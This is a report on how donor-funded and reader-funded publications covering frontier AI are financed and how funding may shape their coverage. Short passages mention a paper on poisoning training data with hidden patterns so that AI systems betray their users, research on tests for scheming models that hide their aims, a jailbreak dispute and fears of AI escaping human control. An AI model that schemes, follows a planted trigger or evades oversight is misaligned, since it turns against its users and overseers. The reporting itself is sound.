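# Donor-funded magazines and newsletters on frontier AI, compared with reader-funded ones

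## What donor-funded AI publications are and who pays for them

Donor-funded AI publications are magazines, news sites and newsletters that cover frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the companies that build them. They get most of their money from grants or large gifts rather than from readers or advertisers. Examples include the quarterly magazine Asterisk, the news site Transformer and the newsletters of AI safety organisations. Reader-funded publications cover the same subject but rely on many small payments from subscribers. Most of the donors give because they are concerned about catastrophic risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes deaths or loss of human control on a very large scale, up to extinction.

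### Why AI has a specialist press

Ordinary newspapers write about AI constantly. The fullest explanation of why a separate AI press is needed comes from an interested party, the Tarbell Center (2025), a nonprofit that funds journalism about AI and publishes Transformer. In an appeal for donations, it argued that most news outlets lack reliable revenue and so neglect slow, expensive work such as investigating AI companies and their lobbying. It said that even technology desks that follow AI closely tend to put model releases and funding deals ahead of technical research findings or policy in China. As a result, it argued, officials and company staff have to make decisions on poor information, and companies can drop their voluntary safety commitments without anyone noticing.

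The claim about money is easy to believe. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, told his readers in 2026 that there have been layoffs in recent years at all three outlets he worked for in the decade before he founded it: the Washington Post, Vox and Ars Technica.

Tarbell also argues in its appeal that newsrooms fall short partly because journalists doubt that AI could transform society within 20 years or endanger it, and that they doubt this because few of them have looked hard at the evidence. Unlike layoffs, this doubt is an opinion, and a donor who pays to change it is funding more than reporting hours. Whether that amounts to educating reporters or recruiting them depends a good deal on whether one thinks the doubters are wrong.

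### Six ways to pay

The simplest form of donor funding is a foundation grant. Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is the main funder of Transformer. It also supports Asterisk, which covers subjects well outside AI, such as housing politics and Bay Area cults, as well as AI itself. Asterisk's *About* page lists donors, subscriptions and a Coefficient Giving grant as the magazine's sources of income, but not how much comes from each.

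Some newsletters have no grant of their own because a parent organisation pays for them from its budget. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, publishes three: the AI Safety Newsletter on policy and industry news, AI Frontiers for essays by specialists, and the ML Safety Newsletter on technical research. The center's *CAIS Publications* promises "No ads and no paywall" and credits the organisation's donors.

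Subscriptions are the main alternative to donations. Timothy B. Lee, whose newsletter Understanding AI has a staff of two, said in June 2026 that subscriptions had been his only significant income over the past year. Fewer than 1 percent of the newsletter's subscribers pay. When it launched, Lee wrote in *About Timothy B. Lee* that he had no outside investors or donors and hoped to live on income from readers alone. He has since added advertising, which paying readers do not see. Under the newsletter's *Our advertising principles*, he turns down sponsors he is likely to write about, such as Anthropic or Nvidia.

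Zvi Mowshowitz also takes paid subscriptions, but everything on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase is free, including long weekly updates on AI that cover catastrophic risk. He asks people to pay only if they want to give him money and can afford it. He also consults for $1,000 an hour.

An author with another job may not need income from a newsletter. In *Why this is not a paid newsletter*, Henry Farrell, the academic who writes Programmable Mutter, explains that his university post lets him write 4,000 words on the political economy of AI without worrying who unsubscribes. Jack Clark's job raises more questions, because he writes Import AI, a weekly newsletter on AI research, and co-founded Anthropic, a frontier AI company. *Commissioner — Jack Clark*, a profile from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, gives his current title as Head of Public Benefit at Anthropic and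 puts the newsletter's readership at more than 100,000 people a week. Clark discloses his employer and presents the newsletter as his own attempt to explain a fast-moving technical field to a large public. He offers paying subscribers comments and early access to some essays, although *Import AI*, the newsletter's page in the Reletter directory, lists only free issues. Anthropic, rather than the newsletter, presumably provides his living.

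A company can also pay for a publication outright. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z, publishes a free weekly newsletter on AI policy. Its writers include the firm's chief legal and policy officer and its head of government affairs, according to Reletter's *a16z AI Policy Brief*. Another writer, Matt Perault, oversees the firm's AI policy strategy and helps the companies it has invested in with AI policy, according to a16z's *Policy & Regulation*. The newsletter's positions fit those jobs. For example, a16z's *Who Regulates AI?* objected that many state bills would burden the building of models with paperwork when they should target harmful uses. In *The Precautionary Empire*, a16z openly described its policy programme as a way to stand up for "builders and innovators" against advocacy groups whose work, in its view, often protects the largest companies.

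| Way of paying | Publication | Owner | Main payer | Price to the reader | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation grant | Transformer | Tarbell Center | Coefficient Giving | Free | News site and email newsletter |
| Foundation grant, with gifts and subscriptions | Asterisk | Obelus, Inc., a nonprofit | Donors, including Coefficient Giving | Paid print subscription; free mailing list | Four print issues a year and a blog |
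| Parent organisation's budget | AI Safety Newsletter | Center for AI Safety | The organisation's donors | Free | Email newsletter |
| Subscriptions | Understanding AI | Timothy B. Lee | Paying subscribers | Some posts free; $79 a year before discounts | Newsletter with two reporters |
| Voluntary subscriptions | Don't Worry About the Vase | Zvi Mowshowitz | Subscribers and, reportedly, private patrons | Free | Blog and newsletter, about five posts a week |
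| Advertising, as a supplement | Understanding AI | Timothy B. Lee | Sponsors outside its usual coverage | Ads for non-paying readers only | Labelled sponsor messages |
| Author's other job | Import AI | Jack Clark | Clark's post at Anthropic (inferred) | Free, with an optional paid tier | Weekly newsletter |
| Author's other job | Programmable Mutter | Henry Farrell | His university post | Free | Essays, roughly weekly |
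| Company money | a16z AI Policy Brief | a16z | a16z | Free | Weekly newsletter |

The table simplifies how these publications are funded. It lists "private patrons" for Mowshowitz because the blogger Jenn writes in *Notes on Patronage* that anonymous patrons support his writing full-time and that this is why he publishes five times a week. She gives no names or sums. If she is right, a few large gifts may matter more to him than many small ones, and "reader-funded" describes his blog only loosely. He was also one of the evaluators in a 2025 grant round that recommended money for both Tarbell and the Center for AI Safety, and his profile on the funding platform Manifund describes him as primarily concerned with existential risk from AI.

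Donor money has also reached Lee's newsletter. Its second reporter, Kai Williams, described himself in a biography on Reletter as "supported through the Tarbell Center". On 1 June 2026 Understanding AI (2026) told subscribers that their money "now" directly supported him, which suggests that it had not done so before. For a time, then, philanthropists helped pay for a reporter at a publication otherwise funded by readers. It is most useful to distinguish these publications by their main source of funding, which can change from year to year.

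### The main donors

Three donors repeatedly fund these publications, and all have links to effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good per dollar or hour. Many funders of AI safety come from this movement. Not all its adherents put AI first, but people who rank causes this way have an obvious reason to take seriously an argument that a neglected danger could kill everyone.

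Coefficient Giving is the largest of these funders. It mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, a former journalist. When it took its new name in November 2025, Coefficient Giving (2025) put its total giving at more than $4 billion. Its communications director wrote in *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) that for most of its history it had worked primarily as "outsourced staff" for the couple's foundation, Good Ventures. Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* notes that Good Ventures has no employees of its own. Coefficient Giving looks for causes that are important, neglected and tractable. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Major-Gift Fundraising* lists global health, animal rights, AI safety and the effective altruism community among the beneficiaries. Other donors now give on its advice too, but mostly to global health,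 so its AI grants probably still depend on Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune.

Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, gives mostly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The introduction to *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2018* (2018) calls him a longtime effective altruist who supports the study of existential risk. In *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (2025), Tallinn reports $51 million in grants for 2024.

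The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes how Tallinn chooses recipients with the help of evaluators. Each evaluator estimates how much good further money would do at each applicant. Tallinn enters figures for how much he wants to defer to each evaluator, software combines the two sets of numbers into proposed grants, and he can then adjust the result. Twelve evaluators took part in 2025, and the round came to about $34 million. When it announced its 2026 rounds, the fund warned that, if humanity is careless, AI "could entirely replace the human species".

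The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, campaigns and makes grants. The institute's *Finances* names the programmer Vitalik Buterin as its largest donor by far. Part of his 2021 gift serves as an endowment, and he has no role in the institute's decisions. The institute spent $46 million in 2025, including about $27 million on grants to other charities and nearly $6 million on media and outreach. It refuses money from AI companies. Its tie to effective altruism is looser and comes through its funders. *Future of Life Institute*, an entry on the movement's online forum, records early grants of $1.9 million from Open Philanthropy and $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

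The donors also overlap. Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute and sits on its board, and SCAI's short biography, *Jaan Tallinn*, says he is also on the board of the Center for AI Safety. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* (2026) lists eleven past or present funders of Tarbell, including all three of these donors and smaller ones such as the Robert and Virginia Shiller Foundation. Several of the eleven belong to one circle of people who know each other and share a view of AI, which matters more for independence than the number of funders.

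### How money could affect what a publication prints

A funder can influence a publication by choosing whom to fund, without intervening in any story. When coverage matches a donor's views because the donor picked people who already agreed, the match is a selection effect. Shakeel Hashim, the editor of Transformer, was previously an editor at the Economist and head of communications at the Centre for Effective Altruism. His colleagues came from the Guardian, the New Statesman, Forbes and Vox. Hashim's career is consistent with selection, but it doesn't show that he would edit differently for another funder. Tarbell says it picks journalists for its fellowships on "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*.

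Money from donors and from readers also affects the choice of subjects. Transformer's editors say they cover AI in the belief that it might soon transform society and might endanger it, and a donor who shares that belief has good reason to renew the grant. Jenn, who organises meetups on a grant from an effective altruism fund, has to report to the fund twice a year on what she achieved, in terms that fit the funding. She advises grantees to ask what work their funder unintentionally discourages. Farrell argued that writers who depend on subscribers drift towards common topics and common ways of treating them. Drifting towards what paying readers already want to hear is called audience capture.

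Subscriptions give a writer a reason to put articles behind a paywall, while donors and companies usually want readers more than revenue. Free access is therefore weak evidence of a publisher's motives, since the a16z brief and the AI Safety Newsletter are both free.

Finally, readers may discount what they read once they know who paid for it. The two standard defences are an editorial firewall, which bars funders from choosing stories and from seeing or changing them before publication, and disclosure, which means telling readers in the article itself about a financial or personal tie to someone it covers. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* (2025) commits its staff to both. Disclosure can reassure readers, but it can also give critics material. When NBC ran work by a Tarbell fellow, it told its audience that Tarbell paid the fellow's salary and received some of its own funding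 from the Future of Life Institute, and the Washington Examiner made that tie part of a critical article. Tarbell also appears to consider the reputation of its funding sources. In September 2026 it returned $28,650 that it had raised through Manifund, because the platform had hired Caroline Ellison, a central figure in the fraud at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

If funding matters, it should affect a publication's sourcing (where its writers get their information and whom they quote), its tone on catastrophic risk, how many policymakers read it, and its credibility with readers and critics. A difference between donor-funded and reader-funded titles on any of these would not prove that funding was the cause, because the two kinds also differ in staff, age and purpose. Williams moved from Tarbell's support to subscribers' money while staying at the same newsletter under the same editor.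 This is close to a clean comparison, but he is only one reporter.

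## What the grants pay for at Asterisk and Transformer

Coefficient Giving began funding Asterisk and Transformer at different stages. It funded Asterisk before the magazine's first issue came out. Transformer began as one journalist's private email and later grew into a newsroom with donor money.

### Asterisk's grants and accounts

In January 2022 Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, recommended a grant of $730,000 to "incubate and launch" Asterisk, a quarterly journal on effective altruism and other subjects. It followed with $937,231 in April 2023. Open Philanthropy's *Obelus — Asterisk* lists a third grant, of $1,134,769, in May 2024, which brought the total to $2,802,000. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, also lists the 2024 grant on its site, so the money was almost certainly theirs.

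Asterisk had no company of its own until 2024, so the first two grants went to Effective Ventures Foundation USA, a charity that housed several effective altruism projects. The third went to Obelus, Inc., the nonprofit that now publishes the magazine. Open Philanthropy revised the third figure in September 2024. The second and third amounts look arbitrary but add up to exactly $2,072,000, so the funder may have moved the unspent part of the 2023 grant from Effective Ventures to Obelus. If so, the total is still right, but part of the 2024 grant was not new money.

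The stated purpose of the grants was to build a community. Open Philanthropy placed the first two in its programme for "growing and empowering the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction". It placed the third under Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building, apparently a shorter name for the same programme. That programme is separate from the one on risks from advanced AI, and has also funded the discussion forum LessWrong and a biosecurity course in Cambridge.

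A funder with that aim could reasonably count a magazine as a success if it drew able people into work on catastrophic risks, even if it had few readers and broke no news. Obelus, however, told the tax authorities that its purpose was to educate the public about AI, other emerging technologies, science and global health. A good essay can serve both purposes, which would conflict only if the editors had to choose between a large general audience and a small one of likely recruits.

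Obelus took in $1.27 million in 2024, according to its tax return, which the data site Siviq reproduces. Gifts and grants supplied 98 percent of that, and sales of printed copies of its magazine brought in $12,501, about 1 percent. The public copy of the return omits the donors' names, but if Obelus received all of the May 2024 grant that year, Open Philanthropy provided 91 percent of the gifts and grants.

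Obelus spent $542,823 in the same year. Nearly half went on pay and related costs for a staff of two, the editor Clara Collier and her managing editor. Writers and illustrators received about $111,000. Advertising cost $82,853, more than six times what the printed copies earned, so sales to readers were not supporting Asterisk. The remaining costs included storing and posting copies, the website, rent and consultants, one of whom drew up a fundraising plan.

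In that first year, Collier was the only voting member of Obelus's board, and Obelus told the tax authorities that it "made all material decisions informally". Neither a donor nor anyone else had a board vote to overrule her, so the funder's decision on whether to renew was probably the strongest outside check on the magazine.

### From effective altruism to the Bay Area

Asterisk's articles are free online, but readers pay for the printed magazine, either by subscription or at bookshops and newsstands across the United States. Each print issue has a theme. The magazine's blog, Dagger, publishes mostly shorter pieces.

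Asterisk now calls itself "the little magazine of the San Francisco Bay Area", though it adds that its readers and contributors live all over the world. Its profile on the funding platform Manifund, *Asterisk Magazine*, still has an older description, "a quarterly journal of clear writing and clear thinking about things that matter". Asterisk was using the new description by October 2026, when the editors were commissioning an issue on secrets for winter 2027. Its tax return for 2024 describes a magazine about science, economics, politics, culture and threats to human flourishing and doesn't mention the Bay Area, so the change probably dates from 2025 or 2026. Over roughly the same period, Asterisk acquired a new managing editor and a publisher, Nadia Asparouhova, who also handles large gifts.

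A local identity might appeal to donors with no interest in effective altruism. It need not conflict with the funder's purpose, because many people who work on frontier AI and its risks live in the Bay Area.

Asterisk regularly covers AI but is not an AI magazine. Of the three articles it offers as typical of its range, one is a debate about whether AI will bring economic growth, and the other two are unrelated to AI. Austin Chen of Manifund, who has given Asterisk money, wrote in 2025 that he wished there were a magazine of its quality for AI safety itself. This evidence is too limited to establish what share of recent issues concerns AI, but it shows that the $2.8 million was not all for AI coverage.

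### The AI Blogging Fellowship

The AI Blogging Fellowship is the part of Asterisk's AI work that is easiest to separate from its other work. Asterisk asked donors on Manifund for $70,000 in 2025 to fund this training programme. The editors wanted people who knew some part of the subject well, such as chips, China or technical safety research, but were not comfortable writing in public. Each fellow was to write three blog posts and attend two compulsory meetings a week, one for everybody and one in which a few fellows criticised each other's drafts. Fellows would also have workshops and individual editing. The mentors included the bloggers Scott Alexander and Dean Ball. The budget included $40,000 for a contractor to develop and run the programme over ten weeks, and $30,000 for stipends.

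Asterisk gave two reasons for the fellowship. It thought much of the writing about AI was shallow or written for insiders, and it wanted people who could cover safety research critically and explain it to outsiders. It also wanted to train writers for AI policy organisations, several of which had asked it to suggest candidates. It usually had none. The second reason is close to the community-building purpose of the Open Philanthropy grants. Training staff for policy organisations helps the field, but subscribers would be unlikely to pay for it.

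Asterisk used Manifund because Open Philanthropy had paid for most of its earlier programmes and the editors wanted other donors, "especially for content related to AI". They did not want the magazine or its fellows to seem too close to any one organisation or point of view. The appeal succeeded, with donations of $60,000 and $10,000. The smaller one came from Chen, who called Asterisk one of the biggest successes in public communication around effective altruism. His gift made the magazine a little less dependent on Open Philanthropy, though he belongs to much the same circle as that funder.

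### Transformer's growth into a newsroom

For about a year, Shakeel Hashim sent a private weekly summary of AI news to hundreds of people working on the subject, some in senior positions in government, universities and nonprofits. In 2024 he opened it to everyone as Transformer, a briefing aimed at policymakers. He was by then a journalist-in-residence at the Tarbell Center, and he told readers that everything was free because of Tarbell's support. He warned them that he had strong opinions and some conflicts of interest. Open Philanthropy paid for part of Tarbell's fellowship, and he had advised many AI safety organisations on communications. He said that neither funder controlled what he wrote, but that "the potential for bias is there".

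Tarbell's residencies give experienced journalists time and money for in-depth work on AI. Hashim's residency became a permanent job. In its 2025 appeal for donations, the Tarbell Center said it planned a team of five that would publish several times a week.

Transformer relaunched in September 2025, announcing that it was no longer a mostly one-person newsletter. Jasper Jackson joined from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism as managing editor. Celia Ford, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, became its Bay Area reporter. Jamie Condliffe, a former New York Times editor, took charge of a new section for outside opinion. Transformer has since listed Veronica Irwin among its contacts for confidential sources, bringing the named team to the planned five.

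The articles Hashim picked out in the relaunch announcement suggest what the larger team was for. One examined whether chips could report their own location, as a way to catch smugglers. Another covered UK AI Security Institute researchers' critique of tests for scheming, where an AI model hides what it is trying to do. Ford wrote about the fight over California's AI bill SB 53, and James Ball, a Pulitzer Prize winner, wrote about AI's effect on the environment. Transformer also runs a database of political spending, which Civic Tech Field Guide's *Transformer* lists as the AI Campaign Finance Tracker. The weekly briefing continued.

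### How much money reaches Transformer

Coefficient Giving funds Transformer through Tarbell. Hashim edits Transformer and sits on Tarbell's leadership team.

Tarbell, like Asterisk, started inside another organisation. Cillian Crosson, who had earlier co-founded the nonprofit Training for Good, founded it in 2022. For a time the Tarbell Center operated under Training for Good's name through a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives donations on a project's behalf. Open Philanthropy gave Training for Good an early grant of $575,000 for general running costs and the Tarbell Fellowship, which trains journalists to cover AI. The stated purpose was again to build the community concerned with catastrophic risks. According to Longterm Wiki's *Training for Good — Operating Costs and Tarbell Fellowship*, the funder updated the amount in February 2025, and it now stands at $999,000. The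 funder added the extra $424,000 to an existing entry instead of listing a new grant, so the number of grants is a poor guide to how much support a recipient has had.

Trace, Manifund's database of AI safety grants, draws on public sources. It lists $25,993,457 in grants to the Tarbell Center from 11 funders between 2022 and 2026.

| Funder | Number of grants | Share of total | Approximate amount |
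|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Five | 88.9% | $23.1 million |
| Jaan Tallinn | Three | 8.1% | $2.1 million |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | One | 2.3% | $593,000 |
| Future of Life Institute | One | 0.6% | $150,000 |
| Six individuals, through Manifund | Six | 0.1% | $29,000 |
| Julia Wise and Jeff Kaufman | One | Under 0.1% | $11,000 |

Six of the eleven funders that Trace lists for Tarbell are individuals who gave through Manifund. Their gifts come to $28,650, exactly the sum that Tarbell returned to the platform in September 2026. Without them, Trace lists five funders, and Coefficient Giving and Tallinn account for 97 percent of the money. The Civic Tech Field Guide's entry for the Tarbell Center names seven funders that are missing from Trace, including the Casey & Family Foundation and the grant programme of Scott Alexander's blog, so Coefficient Giving's true share may be slightly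 below 89 percent.

Trace has no separate figure for Transformer, and most of Tarbell's programmes pay for journalism elsewhere. Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* describes a year made up of three months of training, then nine months in a newsroom such as TIME or CBS News. With 16 fellows, the number in 2025, stipends of up to $70,000 each could cost $1.1 million a year. Grants for individual reporting projects cost another $350,000 to $400,000. Roush (2026) reports in *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* that in October 2026 Tarbell pledged at least $10 million by the end of 2027 for other newsrooms and media ventures. The pledge begins with $250,000 for a team at the US public radio network NPR and $480,000 for a new show called "Machine Gods".

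Asterisk's accounts allow a rough guess at what Transformer costs. In 2024 Asterisk spent about $126,000 per employee on pay and related costs. At that rate five people would cost about $630,000 a year, before freelancers and overheads. The real figure could be much higher or lower, since several of Transformer's staff work in Britain and pay may differ from Asterisk's. But it would be a small part of the extra $6.4 million that Tarbell set out to raise for 2026. The $26 million is a much better measure of Tarbell's dependence on Coefficient Giving than of what donors have spent on Transformer.

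### What the grants make possible

The most obvious benefit is free access. Asterisk's costs in 2024 were 43 times what it earned from printed copies. It could have put its articles behind a paywall, but it would have lost readers, and a funder who wants to build a community has no reason to ask for that.

Grants also let a publication serve a small audience. Hashim's private summary had hundreds of readers, and Transformer had about 6,000 subscribers when Tarbell made its 2025 appeal. If Transformer had charged $79 a year, as Understanding AI does, and the same share of its subscribers had paid (under 1 percent), it would have earned less than $5,000 a year. The comparison is a little unfair, because a newsletter for officials and lobbyists could charge their employers far more than $79. But a high price would shut out junior staff and researchers, and without Tarbell's money Hashim would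 have had to wait for such a business to grow.

A third benefit is editing. Three of the five people on Transformer's team are editors, although Hashim also writes. Understanding AI has a staff of two, and both report. Editors allow Transformer to commission freelancers and outside experts to cover subjects that none of its staff knows well. A small newsletter would find it hard to pay for editors out of subscriptions, because they are expensive and readers seldom notice their work.

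Some testimony suggests that time and training improve the reporting. Marius Hobbhahn, who recommended a $10,000 donation to Tarbell, had been a source for several of its journalists. He found that they were often less experienced than their senior colleagues but had read the paper they were asking about, asked critical questions and made fewer factual errors. He is sympathetic to Tarbell, and his remarks concern the fellows rather than Transformer, but he was describing behaviour he had seen himself. Such preparation takes hours that many newsrooms cannot spare.

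Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed Tarbell for potential donors in November 2025. He thought it did useful work and would have been content to see it get much more funding. But he was not sure that journalism needed more investment, since there was more technology reporting every day and he never had trouble finding material. His own blog covers much of the same ground without a Tarbell grant. The case for grants is therefore strongest for work that a commentator cannot easily do from home, such as tracking campaign money or cultivating sources in Congress, and weaker for weekly news summaries like those Transformer began with.

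### Dependence on one donor

Asterisk and Transformer each have a single funder, and losing it would be an emergency, whereas a publication with thousands of paying readers can lose any one of them with little effect.

Asterisk had $724,900 left at the end of 2024. At that year's rate of spending, the money would have lasted about 16 months, until spring 2026, or less if Obelus took over the magazine's costs only partway through 2024. Asterisk was still commissioning articles in October 2026, so it must have received new money. This was most likely another grant from Coefficient Giving, its founding donor, which Asterisk lists as a current funder without giving an amount or a date. Asterisk paid for a fundraising plan in 2024, turned to Manifund in 2025 and now invites major gifts on its website, but Coefficient Giving is the only institutional funder it names.

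Tarbell would find it harder still to replace Coefficient Giving. Excluding refunded gifts, all its other donors in Trace have given about $2.9 million since 2022, less than half of the extra money Tarbell wanted for 2026 alone. Tallinn, the second-largest donor, may be growing in importance, since he gave $807,000 in September 2026, more than a third of his recorded total. But his gifts would have to become several times larger to sustain the organisation, and he shares Coefficient Giving's worry about AI. If both lost interest in journalism for the same reason, Tarbell would have almost no funding left.

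Some donors also object to attempts to spread the risk across more funders. Marcus Abramovitch, who gave Tarbell $7,500 through Manifund, wrote that he was "not a fan of trying very hard for non-OP dollars", meaning money from anyone other than Open Philanthropy. He saw it as a kind of tragedy of the commons. Presumably he thought that small donors' money is scarce and should go to projects that the big funder will not support. If Open Philanthropy would have paid for Tarbell anyway, his $7,500 only saved it that amount. This makes sense for a donor who wants to do the most good per dollar, but a publication gains more than the money from a second donor, who at least proves that it could survive without the first.

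The donors' fortunes may also rise and fall with the AI industry. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026) suspected that Moskovitz and Tallinn were both heavily exposed to it, and asked what would happen to AI safety funding if the leading companies lost, say, 80 percent of their value within two years. One commenter suggested that it might not matter much, because money for AI safety would be less valuable if AI had stalled. That argument may hold for research on how to control very powerful systems, but it is less convincing for journalism, since reporters would need to cover the crash and their salaries would not fall with share prices.

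The AI industry could also produce new donors. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, September 2026) reported that the next wave of AI safety money depended on AI companies' stock market listings, and Anthropic has since gone public. Chen lists employees of frontier AI companies as a source of AI safety funding, and some of them can now use their shares to fund donations. Their money could make Transformer less dependent on Coefficient Giving, but it would come from people with a stake in the companies Transformer covers. Transformer forbids its own staff to own shares in those companies.

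## Newsletters published by AI safety organisations

Unlike Tarbell, which exists to fund journalism, the Center for AI Safety exists to reduce the risks of AI. It does research, campaigns, runs a computing cluster and tries to bring more people into the field. Its newsletters are a small part of that work. Donors support the whole organisation, so they may have no opinion of the newsletters. The organisation's own leaders have the most influence over what appears in them.

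The archive of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* lists twelve issues between 17 June and 24 November 2026, about one a fortnight. Dan Hendrycks, the center's executive director, shares the byline on all of them with Laura Hiscott. Transformer's editorial firewall keeps Coefficient Giving from seeing articles before publication. A similar rule for the center's leaders would prevent Hendrycks from writing the newsletter.

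In early 2026, the Center for AI Safety advertised in its *AI Safety Newsletter #69* for an editor to find compelling stories and "shape how the world understands this fast-moving field". Many magazine editors would like to do that too, but an editor at the center works for an organisation that already has a firm view of how the world should understand AI.

### Covering the center's own research

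The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* consists mostly of short, clear summaries of AI news, with links to the original sources. Issue 74, from June 2026, covered Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI. Hiscott reported complaints that the Pope had left out extinction and avoided hard questions about machines that surpass human intelligence. She also covered an OpenAI model that had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry, and quoted the mathematician Timothy Gowers on why the result mattered.

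The same issue summarised one of the center's own papers, on what it calls AI betrayal. The paper argues that hostile states, companies and individuals will try to turn AI systems against the people who use them. They could, for example, plant text or images with hidden patterns online, which developers would collect as training data. Developers need too much data to check all of it, so the paper concludes that no defence is reliable. It also argues that this threat has a benefit, because leaders who fear that an AI system might be disloyal should be slower to give it weapons or let it build its own successor.

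Hiscott's item was closer to an announcement than to reporting. She made it clear that the center had written the paper, but she quoted nobody outside the center about it. One of her subheadings stated as fact that developers "cannot reliably defend" against betrayal. An outside reporter would probably have asked a security researcher whether the attacks are as cheap as the paper suggests, or a military strategist whether fear of sabotage would slow an arms race or just make it more secret. Hiscott instead connected the paper to an earlier one by the center and recommended reading it in full.

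AI Frontiers, the Center for AI Safety's outlet for outside experts, is better placed to publish objections. The center promises "perspectives and debates", and contributors write under their own names, so readers can consider each writer's record and need not take an essay as the center's position. As with Transformer's opinion section, the publisher chooses the contributors, and the format's value depends on whether the publisher invites people who disagree with it.

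### Issue 86 and the statement against Anthropic

Hendrycks had a more direct interest in the main story of issue 86. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accused Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also said Anthropic had quietly weakened its safety pledges and concluded that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement for building AI as fast as possible.

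The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) described its role in the statement differently in different places. On the statement's website, its name appears only beside Hendrycks's signature, the last on the list, although the contact addresses belong to CAIS. In its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), CAIS said it had "joined" a coalition in signing. But in *AISN #86*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) told subscribers that the statement "was led by CAIS" and now had more than 1,000 signatories. Of the three, the newsletter gave the clearest account of who was behind the campaign. The press release may have been worded as it was because a coalition looks broader when its organiser appears as one signatory among many.

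The newsletter was less detached about the accusations themselves. Hiscott and Hendrycks wrote that the statement "highlighted Anthropic's risk-taking", and introduced its charges with "points out". Both phrases assume that the charges are true, whereas reporters elsewhere attributed them to the critics. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, written for the technology site The Next Web, named the center as the organiser and put its three charges under a heading about what the coalition "alleges". The charges were that Anthropic had warned about self-improving AI while selling it to investors as an advantage, dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and lobbied to weaken safety bills. Combs (2026), in *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say*, attributed the criticism to "petitioners" and "critics".

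"Points out" is defensible for some of these charges. Anthropic did change its policy on pausing in February, and the center's newsletter reported the removal of a "core safety commitment" at around that time. But calling Anthropic reckless, or less safe than its competitors, is a judgement. Constantin's independence was also limited, because she relied heavily on the center's announcement and quoted Hendrycks, and her article made clear who was making the charges more than it tested them.

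*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), a Fortune article, covers the company's wider split with the AI safety movement. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company wanted to show that a company could build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, and to get AI companies competing on safety. Nolan also spoke to three former employees and two people familiar with the company, and quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who said Anthropic did not speak for the AI safety community. Hendrycks would be a source for an article like hers, but in issue 86 he was also a participant and one of the authors.

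The Center for AI Safety's newsletter sometimes presents Anthropic's case. In July, *AISN #76* covered a dispute over a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) that had led the US government to restrict one of Anthropic's models. It reported Anthropic's view, taken from the company's published statements, that the jailbreak was narrow and gave no more help with malicious activities than other public models did. Relying on published statements is a reasonable way to cover a dispute between a company and a government. It works less well when the newsletter's publisher makes a new accusation, because the company may not yet have published an answer.

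OpenAI appears in the headlines or subheadings of five of the newsletter's twelve issues from June to November, and Anthropic in four. These headlines do not suggest a long campaign against Anthropic in particular, either.

### How a grant-funded newsroom differs

Transformer and the center's newsletter both covered the elections of November 2026. Shortly before the vote, AI safety groups insisted that AI would sway voters, while industry-backed groups accused them of preparing to take credit for other people's victories. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Was this the AI election?*, treated both sides as interested parties and concluded that the truth lay between them. They agreed with the industry groups that AI alone was not a top issue for many voters. In one poll, fewer than 0.5 percent of voters named AI or data centres as the most important issue in their choice.

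After the vote, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, called the results a success for supporters of AI regulation. They cited Tomorrow Together, a political action committee that backs such candidates, which had won all six races in which it spent money. A committee can do that by choosing candidates who were likely to win anyway. Hiscott and Hendrycks also said that AI's effect on the congressional results was unclear. In a poll they cited, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, but more named other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living. The two publications took similar positions on this question, and the center's newsletter claimed less than would have suited its publisher.

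The two publications differ less in their conclusions than in their involvement in the events they cover. Issue 85 also covered an argument among safety advocates over whether to persuade companies to stop making AI more capable or to help the most responsible companies stay ahead. Eight days later, the center published a statement attacking the company that presents itself as the responsible one. It would have been hard to recruit so many prominent signatories in eight days, so the center was probably already working on the statement when the issue came out. Transformer's staff may also have opinions on that argument, and most of their money comes from a funder that has taken a side on whether AI is dangerous, but they were not organising one of the campaigns they had to cover.

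A newsroom can also do original reporting. In the week of the election, *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) highlighted Transformer's own scoop about Innovation Council Action, a political group. It reported that the group's directors included executives at the venture capital firm of David Sacks, who has advised Donald Trump on AI. The center's researchers also produce original work, but mainly studies and policy arguments, which its newsletter explains to a wider audience.

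### Newsletters that follow legislation

A narrower subject might leave less room for advocacy. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute writes the EU AI Act Newsletter, which covers only the European Union's main AI law. Readers can check most factual claims about the law against its official text, deadlines and votes. The narrow focus also gives the institute fewer openings to promote unrelated research or campaigns.

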